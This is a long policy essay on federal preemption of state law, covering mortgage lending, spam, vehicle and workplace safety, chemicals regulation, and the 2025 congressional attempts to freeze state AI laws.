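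Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar's *Partial Deregulation and Competition* (2016) found that where national banks had a larger share of the market, other lenders responded to the exemption by offering more loans with adjustable rates, interest-only payments and deferred repayment, features the state laws did not restrict. Loans like these count against state-regulated lenders in the OCC's table, even though the exemption helped to bring them about. Ding and colleagues' study used independent companies to represent normal market conditions, so if competition made those companies' loans riskier, the study understates the exemption's effect.

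Opponents have also made weak arguments. The Center for Responsible Lending reported that national banks' share of the subprime market rose from 9 to 20 percent between 2004 and 2007 in states with stricter laws. But the OCC showed that banks' share of high-priced loans rose in 2007 largely because many independent companies had collapsed. Some of the growth may also have come from lenders changing regulators. Ding and colleagues note that JPMorgan Chase and HSBC switched to national charters after the rule, and that national banks bought independent mortgage companies.

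First Franklin was the company covered by the OCC's Georgia order. In 2006, more than 62 percent of the first mortgages for home purchase that it and National City made were high-priced subprime loans, according to *Neglect and Inaction*. First Franklin ranked seventh on the OCC's list of lenders with the most foreclosures in the hardest-hit cities, though its total includes loans made after it moved to the thrift regulator in late 2006.

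Dugan ended his statement by calling for minimum lending standards that would bind every mortgage lender. He said the crisis would have been much less severe if such rules had been in place ten years earlier. The Fed had the power to write such rules throughout those ten years.

### The reversal of 2010

President Barack Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on July 21, 2010. Under the act, a state consumer finance law can be overridden for national banks only if it discriminates against them, prevents or significantly interferes with the exercise of their powers, or conflicts with another federal law that overrides it. The OCC must make these decisions case by case, support them with substantial evidence, and review them every five years. The act also ended the exemption from state law for mortgage companies owned by national banks, which undid the result in *Watters*.

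The act also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and made it responsible for the consumer rules that the Fed and other agencies had neglected. The act's protections are generally a minimum that states can exceed. Many of the earlier state laws served as models for the act, according to Suffolk University.

Congress required lenders by statute to check borrowers' ability to repay. The statutory requirements would take effect automatically if the new bureau did not issue its mortgage rules by January 21, 2013. The bureau issued the main rule on January 10, and it took effect in January 2014, almost ten years after the OCC's exemption.

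The OCC gave up less than Congress seemed to intend. In 2011 it dropped the words "obstruct, impair, or condition" but kept most of its list of overridden state laws, arguing that the new test overrode those laws too. That left the courts to decide how much power the states had recovered.

### The bureau and bank preemption in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 Russell Vought, the bureau's new acting director, ordered its staff to stop nearly all work. In April the administration tried to dismiss nearly 1,500 of about 1,700 employees, but a federal judge blocked the dismissals. An appeals panel sided with the administration in August, but in December the full court agreed to rehear the case. Congress had meanwhile cut the bureau's annual limit on money from the Fed by nearly half. The administration then argued that the bureau could not lawfully take any money while the Fed was running losses.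 A judge rejected this argument, and in January 2026 Vought requested $145 million.

A weakened federal agency can still limit the states, as the example of medical debt shows. In July 2025 a Texas judge struck down the bureau's rule keeping medical debts off credit reports, as the industry and the bureau's new leadership had asked. In October the bureau issued an interpretation that federal law also overrides state laws on the same subject. Courts are free to reject that interpretation, but if they accept it, neither the federal rule nor the state laws will apply.

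The states have done better in court on banking. New York requires banks to pay at least 2 percent interest on the money that homeowners set aside with them for taxes and insurance. Bank of America said that federal law exempted it, and an appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out that ruling in *Cantero v. Bank of America* in May 2024. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that judges must consider how much a state law interferes with a bank's powers by comparing it with the laws in the Court's earlier cases. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether federal law overrode New York's. In September 2025, a federal appeals court in Boston revived a similar lawsuit over a Rhode Island law.

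In December 2025 the OCC proposed to declare that federal law overrides New York's law on interest on deposits and similar state laws. Unlike in 2004, the OCC needs substantial evidence that a state law significantly interferes with a national bank's powers, and a judge may give its opinion only as much weight as its reasoning deserves. The proposal would not change lenders' duty to check a borrower's ability to repay. Congress wrote that duty into the statute, and borrowers and state attorneys general can enforce it in court if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau does not.

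## California's spam law and the federal law that replaced it

In September 2003, California banned unsolicited commercial e-mail, starting January 1, 2004. A weaker federal law, CAN-SPAM, took effect that day and overrode the ban before it applied. Like the OCC's lending rule, which took effect six weeks later, CAN-SPAM included its own protections, so there was never a period without any rule. But Congress dropped California's main requirement, that advertisers get permission first, and barred states from imposing it.

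### What California passed

The California legislature estimated that about 40 percent of American e-mail traffic was spam and that spam cost organizations in the state more than $1.2 billion a year. It responded with SB 186, which the Assembly passed by 71 votes to 7, according to Plural Policy's *SB 186* (2003). Governor Gray Davis signed the bill on September 23.

The law, as printed in the *2005 California Business and Professions Code Sections 17529-17529.9 E-mail Advertisers* (2005), made it illegal to send unsolicited commercial e-mail from California or to a California address. An advertiser needed the recipients' express consent unless it already had a business relationship with them, such as a past purchase. Companies could keep writing to their customers but had to let them opt out.

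Recipients, e-mail providers and the state attorney general could sue for $1,000 per message, up to $1 million per mailing, without proving a financial loss. If the sender had taken reasonable care to prevent violations, the court had to lower those amounts to $100 and $100,000.

The law also covered the company whose product the message advertised, even if someone else sent it. Kevin Murray, the state senator who sponsored the bill, argued that advertisers were easier to find than spammers because they had to collect payment. "If they have to use Visa or MasterCard, we can get the money," he said, as CBS News reported.

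It is uncertain whether the law would have survived in court. Two days after Davis signed it, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press warned of a possible lawsuit (*California bans spam, but law may be challenged*, 2003).

### The federal law twelve weeks later

President George W. Bush signed the *Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing Act of 2003*, or CAN-SPAM Act, on December 16. Congress was already considering the bill when California enacted SB 186, but the state law gave businesses a reason to want the bill passed by the end of the year. FindLaw's *Congressional Cure-All For Consumers' Clogged Inboxes*, a law-firm article from the time, attributes the strong industry support for the act to its override of state laws, including California's. Hills described the same pattern with car manufacturers, though in this case Congress acted before the state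 law had imposed any costs.

CAN-SPAM allows a company to e-mail strangers until they ask it to stop. Each message must include a working way to opt out and a postal address, and the sender has ten business days to honor a request. The act also bans deceptive subject lines and false information about a message's origin, and it made it a federal crime to hack into computers to send spam. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces most of the act. The federal column below draws on the FTC's *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005).

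| | SB 186 | CAN-SPAM |
|---|---|---|
| First advertisement to a stranger | Illegal without consent | Legal |
| Advertisement to a customer | Legal, with a way to opt out | Legal, with a way to opt out |
| Who may sue | Recipients, e-mail providers, state attorney general | Federal agencies, state attorneys general, Internet providers |
| Amount for each illegal message | $1,000, up to $1 million a mailing | Up to $250 for a state or $100 for a provider, tripled for some methods; FTC penalties of up to $11,000 |
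| Company that advertises in someone else's spam | Liable | Liable if it procured the message; otherwise only the FTC can act, and only over false headers |

Suppose a mattress company buys a list of 5,000 California addresses and sends each one an honest advertisement with an unsubscribe link. It could have owed $1 million under SB 186, but it owes nothing under CAN-SPAM. If 200 companies do the same, each recipient has to opt out 200 times. If a company ignores the request, the recipient can complain to the government but cannot sue.

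CAN-SPAM gave protections to people in states without a spam law, and its prison terms of up to five years are a serious threat to criminal spammers. It also left in place state laws that are not specific to e-mail, such as those on trespass and fraud.

The case for a uniform rule was stronger here than for mortgages. An e-mail address does not reveal where its owner lives, and SB 186 covered any address ordinarily used from a computer in California, so a cautious national company would have had to ask everyone for permission. Under Nash's test, this burden on people in other states is a good reason to override a state law.

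E-mail marketers praised the single standard. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, replied that companies able to profile customers by neighborhood could also keep track of state laws. The marketers' argument supports any single national rule, including one that required consent. Consumer Reports had called the California law a model for the whole country, and Congress could have adopted it.

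### The do-not-e-mail registry

CAN-SPAM left open the possibility of a stronger protection than opting out of one company's mail at a time. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* gave the FTC six months to send Congress a plan and timetable for a national do-not-e-mail registry, which the agency "may" carry out after nine months. Congress had in mind the FTC's do-not-call registry, which held more than 61.5 million numbers by the end of May 2004. In a February 2004 poll, 92 percent of people who had signed up reported fewer telemarketing calls.

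The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) interviewed more than 80 people, ordered seven large Internet providers to supply data and hired three computer scientists. It reported on time, in June 2004. *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004) advised against a registry, mainly because the FTC expected spammers to use it to find working addresses.

Telemarketers can find working phone numbers by dialing in sequence, but spammers have no equally good method for e-mail. A registry would have given them one. An honest marketer would submit its mailing list, and the registry would return it with the registered addresses removed. A spammer could submit a million guessed addresses and compare the returned list with the original. Every address that had been removed would belong to someone who had registered it.

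The companies that proposed registries to the FTC suggested safeguards, but none solved this problem. If the addresses were stored in scrambled form, a spammer could scramble guesses by the same public method and compare the results. Secret test addresses, planted to detect misuse, would reveal a leak only after it had happened. Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, told the FTC that it would urge all 42 million of its subscribers not to sign up if marketers received copies of the registry.

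The FTC also doubted that it could catch violators. Phone companies bill callers and so keep a record of who made each call, but spammers can forge the origin of an e-mail. One Internet provider collected more than 45 million spam messages in 2003 and could link only 2.6 million of them to anyone. It gathered enough evidence to sue or warn 91 parties, spending an average of 133 hours of legal work on each.

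The FTC considered two designs that would have kept individual addresses secret. In one, marketers would send their advertisements through a central service that never showed them the list. The FTC expected most spammers to evade the service, and routing all e-mail through it would have created a single point of failure.

In the other design, a provider such as AOL could register its whole domain, and marketers would need permission to write to any address there. The FTC objected that providers already banned unsolicited bulk mail and spammers ignored the bans. That is a good reason to doubt that a domain registry would have reduced criminal spam, but law-abiding companies would probably have complied, and theirs was the mail SB 186 could most easily have stopped. The FTC gave little weight to that benefit.

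The FTC proposed to work first on authentication, a way of proving which domain a message came from, and to consider a registry only if spam remained a serious problem. It held a conference on authentication in late 2004. In December 2005 it reported that no technical advance had removed the risk of misuse, and it has never created a registry. Congress had permitted a registry but not required one, so nobody could sue the FTC for failing to act, the way the Natural Resources Defense Council had sued the Department of Energy over appliance standards. Marketers were protected from state consent laws whether or not the FTC created a registry.

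### Spam before and after 2004

The available figures on spam do not show a clear effect from the new law. MessageLabs, an e-mail security company, put spam at 63 percent of e-mail worldwide in late December 2003. The share rose until July 2004 and had fallen to 65 percent a year later. AOL said the spam reaching its members fell by three-quarters between 2003 and 2004.

Better filters explain much of the drop in spam that reached people. Some providers told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that they blocked more than 80 percent of incoming mail before it entered their networks. Neither SB 186 nor CAN-SPAM interfered with this blocking. Meanwhile, spammers sent more of their mail through networks of home computers they had secretly taken over, now called botnets. Estimates of the share of spam sent this way ranged from 60 to 80 percent. The FTC concluded that it could not measure CAN-SPAM's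 effect by the amount of spam, because changes in technology and spammers' tactics mattered so much.

Compliance with the act depended on the sender. The FTC studied 100 leading online retailers in 2005 and found that all offered a way to opt out and 89 percent honored requests. MX Logic, a filtering company, checked random samples of unsolicited commercial e-mail and found that on average about 3 percent complied, ranging from 0.54 percent in January 2004 to 7 percent that December.

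These figures cannot show what SB 186 would have achieved, because its consent rule never took effect in any state. The closest test was in the United Kingdom, which in December 2003 began requiring consent for e-mail to individuals. Spam made up 54.9 percent of British e-mail that month and 60.1 percent the following April. The increase is weak evidence against consent rules, because it covers four months when spam was rising worldwide and much of it came from other countries. In early 2004 an American provider found that 56 percent of the spam reaching its customers had passed through machines outside the United States.

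There is better reason to doubt that SB 186 would have stopped criminal spammers. Several states had already required advertisers to put "ADV:" in the subject line, but the FTC found the label on only 2 percent of the spam it analyzed. Murray's plan to trace payments would also have been harder than it sounded. Spammers used offshore banks and stolen credit cards, so tracing was slow and often failed.

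SB 186 would probably have most affected traceable companies that sent honest advertisements to strangers. CAN-SPAM made that mail legal nationwide, and the FTC's figures do not count it separately. Californians also lost the right to sue over it. By late 2005, state attorneys general had brought only three federal cases under CAN-SPAM. A representative of California's attorney general told the FTC that penalties under state law would have been easier to obtain.

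### Lawsuits over deception

CAN-SPAM does not override state laws to the extent that they prohibit "falsity or deception" in a commercial e-mail. California could therefore still ban forged headers and misleading subject lines, and by 2005 recipients could collect $1,000 for each of these messages too. How much power states kept depended on what counted as deception.

In *Omega World Travel v. Mummagraphics* (2006), a small web company sued under Oklahoma law over 11 e-mails advertising cruises. The messages contained errors, including a nonworking sender address, but they clearly identified the advertiser and gave several ways to contact it. The federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states ruled that Congress had left in place only state laws against deception of the kind that would support a traditional fraud claim, so states could not penalize immaterial mistakes.

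The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and Washington, took a similar view in *Gordon v. Virtumundo* (2009). James Gordon had collected thousands of marketing e-mails on his own domain and sued under Washington's 1998 spam law. He complained that the sender lines did not name the marketing company, though the sending domains were registered to it. The court held that incomplete information was not deception and that federal law overrode his claim. It also held that Gordon could not sue under CAN-SPAM because he had not suffered the kind of harm an Internet provider does.

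On April 17, 2025, the Washington Supreme Court ruled in *Brown v. Old Navy* that the state's spam law bans any false or misleading information in an email's subject line, even if the line does not hide that the message is an advertisement. Customers had complained of subject lines such as "Today Only" for sales that lasted longer. The vote was 5 to 4, according to K&L Gates' *Washington Supreme Court Increases Risks of Lawsuits* (2025). Exaggeration such as "Best Deals of the Year" remains legal, according to Fenwick's *Washington Supreme Court Expands Email Subject Line Restrictions Under CEMA*.

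The penalty is $500 an e-mail, so one false subject line sent to 100,000 Washington residents could cost a retailer $50 million. *Time to "Re:" Think Your Marketing Emails* (Sheridan, Brooks and Dicksonn, 2025), written from the retailers' side, reports that more than 30 class actions followed within about six months. Retailers have argued that CAN-SPAM overrides the Washington law, but several federal trial judges had rejected that defense by March 2026, according to Inside Class Actions' *District Courts Appear Skeptical of CAN‑SPAM Preemption and Constitutional Challenges to CEMA* (2026). Those rulings can be reconciled with *Gordon* because the customers say the retailers made false statements, whereas Gordon objected to missing information. An appeals court could still decide that misstating a sale's closing date is too minor to count as deception.

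The Washington suits are the closest evidence of how Californians might have used their right to sue. Senator John McCain predicted in 2004 that private suits would burden legitimate businesses while spammers went unpunished, and most defendants in the new cases are well-known retailers. But these retailers are accused of misleading their customers, whereas SB 186 would have let people sue companies even over truthful emails sent without permission.

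## Laws that keep state rules until the federal rule is in force

CAN-SPAM overrode California's consent rule on a fixed date. Some other statutes override state rules only where a federal rule on the same subject is in force, so state law continues if the agency is late in issuing its rule. Congress used versions of this condition for vehicles in 1966, workplaces in 1970 and chemicals in 2016.

### Vehicles: a brake standard that a court suspended

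The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 required federal safety standards for new vehicles. It barred states from having a different standard "[w]henever a Federal motor vehicle safety standard ... is in effect" for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance. A federal rule on brakes therefore did not affect a state rule on seats, and a state could still enforce a standard identical to the federal one. Congress has since reworded the clause but kept the condition, according to a Duke University guide to preemption clauses (2021).

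In *Freightliner Corp. v. Myrick* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the condition to a federal brake standard that had been written but was not in force. In two accidents in Georgia, 18-wheel trucks without antilock brakes braked suddenly and jackknifed into oncoming traffic. One accident left Ben Myrick paraplegic and brain damaged, and the other killed Grace Lindsey. The manufacturers, Freightliner and Navistar, were sued for negligent design under state common law and argued that the federal standard overrode the claims.

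Federal regulators issued that standard in 1970. It required trucks with air brakes to stop within set distances, such as 217 feet from 60 miles an hour on a dry road, without leaving a 12-foot lane or locking their wheels. Manufacturers could meet these distances only with antilock brakes, and several complained that the devices were unreliable. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) rejected the complaint in 1974. In 1978 a federal appeals court suspended the standard because the agency had not considered how often the devices failed on the road. NHTSA then exempted trucks from the stopping distances but left the old text in the Code of Federal Regulations so that it could easily reinstate the requirements. In 1995 trucks still had no federal stopping distance in force.

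At oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court, a justice told the manufacturers' lawyer, Charles Fried, that no federal standard seemed to be in effect. The manufacturers argued that the absence of regulation was itself a form of regulation. Justice Clarence Thomas rejected this in the Court's opinion. He wrote that NHTSA had never decided that trucks should be free of all rules on stopping distance, and that the standard had lapsed only because a court found the agency's evidence too weak. States therefore remained free to set their own standards.

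After deciding that the override clause did not apply, Thomas considered whether the lawsuits still conflicted with federal law, and found that they did not. A company could obey both federal and state law, because federal law required nothing of it on antilock brakes. A verdict against the manufacturers would not frustrate any federal purpose either, since the agency had adopted no policy on the subject. But Thomas rejected the lower court's view that an express override clause rules out asking whether state and federal law conflict. The Court relied on that point five years later in *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.*, an airbag case in which a federal standard was in force.

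*Myrick* did not settle what happens when an agency deliberately chooses to have no rule. Such a choice does not usually displace state law by itself. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Court allowed a lawsuit over a boat motor without a propeller guard, even though the Coast Guard had studied guards and decided not to require them. But Congress can write a statute under which a decision not to regulate overrides state rules, as it did in the 1978 appliance law.

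The truck manufacturers had a fair complaint about the result. The appeals court that suspended the standard had found a "strong probability" that antilock brakes made the roads more dangerous. After *Myrick*, a jury could hold a company liable for leaving out a device that federal judges had thought hazardous in the 1970s. The ruling left open whether the trucks were defective and let the injured people try to prove it.

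### Workplaces: free until a standard, then only with a plan

Congress wrote a similar condition into section 18 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. States may regulate any workplace safety issue on which "no standard is in effect" under the act. Once the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issues a standard, a state may regulate that issue only under a plan that OSHA has approved, with standards at least as effective as the federal ones. More than 20 states have plans that cover private employers. The other states generally cannot set stricter rules for those employers on issues that a federal standard covers.

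Colorado has no such plan, but in 2022 it could still require employers to give farm workers shade and water in hot weather, because OSHA had no heat standard. Illinois tried to license people who handle hazardous waste, but OSHA had already issued training rules for the same workers. In *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that the act overrode the Illinois laws. Illinois argued that its laws also protected the public, but the Court held that this second purpose did not exempt laws that directly regulated worker safety.

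Congress also let the Labor Department agree that a state could keep enforcing its own standards for the first two years, or until the department ruled on the state's plan if that came sooner. OSHA could adopt existing federal and industry standards without the usual public comment, and it adopted a large set in May 1971, five months after President Nixon signed the act. Many of them were outdated or trivial, and in 1978 OSHA revoked more than 900.

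### Chemicals: a freeze with an end date

In June 2016 Congress rewrote much of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the main federal law on industrial chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must now choose high-priority chemicals, evaluate their risks and restrict those that pose an unreasonable risk. Michal Freedhoff, who helped negotiate the changes, recalled that manufacturers supported greater federal oversight largely to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Holland & Knight's *In the Headlines* (2026).

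The manufacturers got part of the override before any federal restriction existed. Once EPA publishes the scope of an evaluation, meaning the uses and dangers it will study, states may not adopt new restrictions covering those uses and dangers. This freeze ends when EPA publishes the evaluation or the legal deadline for it passes, whichever comes first, so EPA cannot prolong the freeze by being late. The table is based on the preemption section of the act in the U.S. Code.

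| Stage | May a state adopt a new restriction? | May it enforce one adopted earlier? |
|---|---|---|
| EPA has not yet published the scope | Yes | Yes |
| EPA is evaluating the chemical, before its deadline | No, unless it gets a waiver | Yes |
| EPA has missed the deadline for the evaluation | Yes | Yes |
| EPA has found an unreasonable risk, but its rule has not taken effect | Yes | Yes |
| EPA's rule has taken effect, or EPA has found no unreasonable risk | No, unless it gets a waiver | Only if the act spares it or EPA grants a waiver |

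EPA has two to three years to write its restrictions, according to Toxic-Free Future's *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety*, and a state can act during that time. As under the 1978 appliance law, a federal decision can override state rules without imposing a federal one. But EPA must first evaluate the chemical and find that it poses no unreasonable risk, and opponents can challenge that finding in court.

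The act preserves two groups of older state laws. States may keep enforcing restrictions on specific chemicals that they adopted before April 22, 2016, two months before the reform became law. They may also keep acting under any state law in effect on August 31, 2003. This second exemption protects California's Proposition 65, a 1986 law on toxic chemicals. The act also preserves injury lawsuits, unlike patients' claims under ERISA.

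A state can ask for a waiver for newer restrictions. During the freeze, EPA must grant one if the state's concern is based on peer-reviewed science and its rule would not unduly burden interstate commerce or violate federal law. EPA must also grant one if the state passed its law or proposed its rule early enough, generally before the agency published the scope. If EPA does not answer within 110 days, the waiver automatically counts as approved ten days later, and nobody can challenge that approval in court.

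A waiver from the permanent override is harder to get than a waiver before a federal rule exists. The state must show "compelling conditions", EPA has discretion to refuse, and the request is not approved automatically if EPA misses its 180-day deadline.

The Environmental Defense Fund (2016) put the freeze's maximum length at 2.5 to 3.5 years. It also noted that EPA must leave at least a year between naming a chemical for possible priority and publishing the scope, which gives states time to act first.

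These boundaries can be hard to apply. For example, the act normally leaves in place state rules adopted under a law from before 2003, but such a rule may conflict with a federal restriction on the same use. EPA's frequently asked questions include whether federal law overrides the state rule in that case.

### What happened when EPA was late

In December 2019 EPA designated its first 20 high-priority chemicals. The act gave it three years to evaluate them, or three and a half with an extension, so the last possible date was June 2023. EPA had finished none by then, and it completed the first in September 2024. By late June 2026 it had completed ten, and a court-approved settlement required the other ten by December 31, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). Seven of those remaining did not yet have a draft evaluation.

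The freeze on these chemicals began with the final scopes in 2020 and ended in 2023. If it had lasted until the federal work was complete, states would have waited at least three more years for some of them.

EPA has also been late at the start of the process. It designated five more chemicals in December 2024 and had six months to issue final scopes for them, but by mid-2026 it had published only one draft scope, for vinyl chloride. The freeze had not started for any of the five, although the three-year period for evaluating them had begun. If EPA had issued the final scopes in December 2026, the freeze could have lasted no more than 18 months. Under the law, each such delay shortens the manufacturers' protection.

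Restrictions are even further behind. EPA must issue a final rule within two years of finding an unreasonable risk, and it may extend its rulemaking deadlines by up to two years in total.

| Chemical | Evaluation finished | Final rule due without an extension | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Bromopropane, a solvent | August 2020 | August 2022 | Proposed in August 2024 |
| HBCD, a flame retardant | September 2020 | September 2022 | No proposal |
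| N-methylpyrrolidone, a solvent | December 2020 | December 2022 | Proposed in June 2024 |
| Pigment Violet 29 | January 2021 | January 2023 | Proposed in January 2025 |

These four chemicals were among the first ten that EPA evaluated after the reform, and the freeze never applied to those ten. This allowed New York in 2019 to limit 1,4-dioxane, a likely carcinogen, in cleaning products and cosmetics. EPA finished evaluating 1,4-dioxane in 2020 and supplemented the evaluation in 2024, but in 2026 its schedule still listed the date of a proposed rule as "to be determined". A federal override in 2016 would have prevented New York's limits.

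Bloomberg Law's *Delays in EPA's Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (May 2026) reported that a missed federal deadline had left states free to regulate more than a dozen chemicals, but that few had written comparable rules. A state's power to regulate doesn't protect its residents if the state doesn't use it. Studying a chemical takes scientists and money, and a state that does the work may lose its rule when the federal one takes effect.

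Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that advises chemical companies, counted 38 chemicals at some stage of evaluation or restriction in its forecast for 2026. Some of the delay came from outside the agency, as companies sued over finished rules, including those on methylene chloride and trichloroethylene. In May 2026 EPA postponed the effective date of some provisions of the trichloroethylene rule until the court cases end. Under the act, EPA's restrictions override state law only after they take effect, so a state could argue that it may still regulate the uses those provisions cover.

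### Attempts to rewrite the chemicals act

Chemical companies, unhappy with how slowly EPA reviewed new chemicals, pressed Congress in 2025 and 2026 to change the law. EPA's power to charge the companies fees was also due to expire on September 30, 2026, unless Congress renewed it.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's January 14 *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would have renewed the act's fees for ten years and narrowed what EPA evaluates. Bergeson and Schmit (2026), in *House Releases Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize TSCA*, predicted that public health groups and Senate Democrats would not support such a broad rewrite. At a January 22 hearing, the two parties disagreed sharply over whether the draft would help or harm industry and health, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawmakers, Witness Clash Over Draft Bill Revising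 Chemicals Law* (2026).

The draft did not amend the rules on state law, but one small change elsewhere might have altered their effect. A state loses its power to restrict a chemical when EPA makes "the determination described in" another section of the act, which covers only findings that a chemical poses no unreasonable risk. The draft deleted the words that limit that section to such findings. Read literally, the act would then have let a finding that a chemical is dangerous override state restrictions at once, while the federal rule could be years away.

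The drafters may not have intended this. Bergeson and Schmit describe the change as a way to let people challenge every evaluation in court without waiting for a rule. The heading of the provision on state law refers to chemicals "found not to present an unreasonable risk or restricted", which would help a state argue for the narrower reading. Still, the example shows how amending one part of a statute can undo a careful sequence in another.

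The Senate committee's draft concentrated on new chemicals and fees. In the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *A Legislative Hearing to Examine a Discussion Draft* (2026), Senator Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, complained that companies were moving the development of safer chemicals abroad. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, said the fees paid for a quarter of the program that reviews new chemicals, and offered to support a simple renewal if the parties could not agree on improvements. SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) reports that in August more than 30 scientists, health professionals and advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA).

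Congress then postponed the rewrite. A spending law that President Trump signed on September 2 extended the fees until December 11, 2026 (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*). In November Democrats won control of both chambers (Aidala, 2026, *After the Midterms*), so a bill like the House draft is less likely to pass in the next Congress. Congress can still reduce what EPA gets done by cutting its budget or letting the fees expire, which would leave the states free to act for longer.

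### Hammer clauses: a penalty for missing the date

Keeping state rules in force does not protect people in states that have none. A hammer clause can protect them too, because the rule it imposes applies nationwide.

In the hazardous-waste amendments of November 1984, Congress banned the disposal of untreated hazardous waste on land. The ban took effect for each group of wastes on a set date unless EPA had issued treatment standards by then. The first date, for solvents and dioxins, was in November 1986, and the last was in May 1990. Companies that produced waste could lose their cheapest way to get rid of it, so they too wanted EPA to finish the standards on time.

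EPA issued its main rule for each group on schedule, far better than its usual record. The penalty was weaker for two of the middle groups because waste without a standard could still go to a landfill with modern liners if its producer certified that no practical treatment was available. EPA left some wastes in those groups without standards until 1990, when the complete ban was about to begin.

Because EPA moved quickly, it had to redo part of the May 1990 rule. In 1992 a federal appeals court threw out that part because it let companies dilute some flammable and corrosive wastes without treating the toxic chemicals in them.

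The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of November 1990 set a different penalty for delay. Congress told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to propose rules for nutrition labels within one year and complete them within two. If the FDA missed the second deadline, November 8, 1992, the proposed rules would become final. It missed that deadline because its parent department and the Department of Agriculture, which regulates meat labels, disagreed about the design. President George H. W. Bush settled the dispute in December, and the FDA published its final rules on January 6, 1993.

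The proposed rules had legally become final, but this had little practical effect because companies did not have to change most labels until May 1994. The clause may still have helped, because neither department could block the labels indefinitely by refusing to agree. Congress also did not override state nutrition labeling rules until the federal requirements took effect, so a longer dispute would not have left consumers with neither state nor federal rules.

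The consumer bureau issued its mortgage rules, which were backed by a similar clause, on time. Agencies met the main deadlines in two of these three cases and missed by two months in the third, which is better than the roughly even odds for ordinary deadlines. But Congress could agree on a fallback for these subjects, so we can't conclude from them that a hammer clause would work as well elsewhere.

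A hammer is a rule that takes effect automatically if an agency misses its deadline. If the hammer is weaker than the rule the agency would write, companies gain from delay. For landfills, Congress chose a hammer that companies disliked more than the rule the agency was likely to write.

### What companies pay for the delay

Companies go without uniform rules until the federal rule is in force. Truck manufacturers had no uniform brake standard from the late 1970s, when the federal one lapsed, until the 1990s. During that time, a jury in one state could accept a design that a jury in another found negligent. Freedhoff has said that the 2016 chemicals reform has not worked as Congress intended either.

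These costs fall on companies that may have done nothing to cause the delay, but they also give companies a reason to want the agency funded and on time. Hills thinks an early override removes that pressure. Experience under the chemicals act suggests that the pressure is weak if states rarely use their power. Few states have regulated the chemicals on which federal action is overdue, so manufacturers have faced little of the patchwork of state rules that would make a federal rule attractive.

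A weak federal rule can also satisfy the condition, because the clauses on vehicles and chemicals depend on whether a rule is in effect, regardless of how strict it is. EPA must now restrict a dangerous chemical until it no longer presents an unreasonable risk. The House draft would have required the agency only to "minimize, to the extent reasonably feasible" the risk, and the resulting rule would still have overridden stricter state laws for the same uses.

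## The attempts of 2025 and 2026 to stop state AI laws without a federal one

Under the vehicle and chemicals laws, most state rules last at least until federal regulators have acted. In May 2025, by contrast, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years without setting a federal rule or ordering an agency to write one. The Senate removed the provision in July. President Trump has since tried to hold back state AI laws through the executive branch, which cannot override them by itself.

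### The ten-year moratorium

The House put the moratorium in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a package of tax and spending cuts that it passed 215 to 214 on May 22, 2025. The moratorium would have barred states from regulating "artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems", according to KUNC's *As Colorado wrestles with how to regulate AI in business decisions* (2025). Automated decision systems go well beyond chatbots and include software that helps employers and lenders choose among applicants.

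Supporters described the moratorium as a pause that would give Congress time to write national rules. The bill contained no draft of those rules and set no date for them. It included $500 million to put commercial AI into federal computer systems.

The earlier worked example covered ten years, so in that example a ten-year freeze has the same effect as repeal. With the same figures, the freeze is better than keeping the state rules only if the chance of a federal replacement is above 71 percent. Nothing in the House bill made a replacement more likely.

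Forty state attorneys general from both parties told Congress in a May letter that the bill offered nothing to replace the state laws it would block. In June Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no, a change that would have defeated the bill.

### A condition on broadband money

Senate Republicans were using a budget procedure that lets a bill pass with a simple majority but excludes provisions without a real effect on the budget. A plain ban on state laws was unlikely to qualify. The Senate Commerce Committee, under Ted Cruz of Texas, therefore turned the ban into a condition on money from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion to extend high-speed internet.

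According to *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025), the final drafts would have added $500 million to BEAD and required only the states that took a share of it to pause their AI laws. An equal split among the 56 states and territories would have given each about $9 million. By accepting that money, a state would have put at risk its share of the original program, which averaged about $760 million.

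The change also weakened the case for uniformity. Bullock quotes two commentators, Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who pointed out that small conservative states with large rural populations needed the broadband money, while California and New York could turn it down and keep enforcing their laws. Companies would still have faced the strictest rules in the largest markets.

On June 29 Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed on a five-year version. It exempted state laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices, and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. But a law was exempt only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, so companies could have challenged many of the laws the exemptions appeared to protect. In the worked example, a five-year freeze is better than keeping the old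 rules if the chance of a replacement is above 56 percent.

Blackburn withdrew her support the next day. She said Congress should not block the states until it had passed its own protections, such as a children's online safety law and a privacy law.

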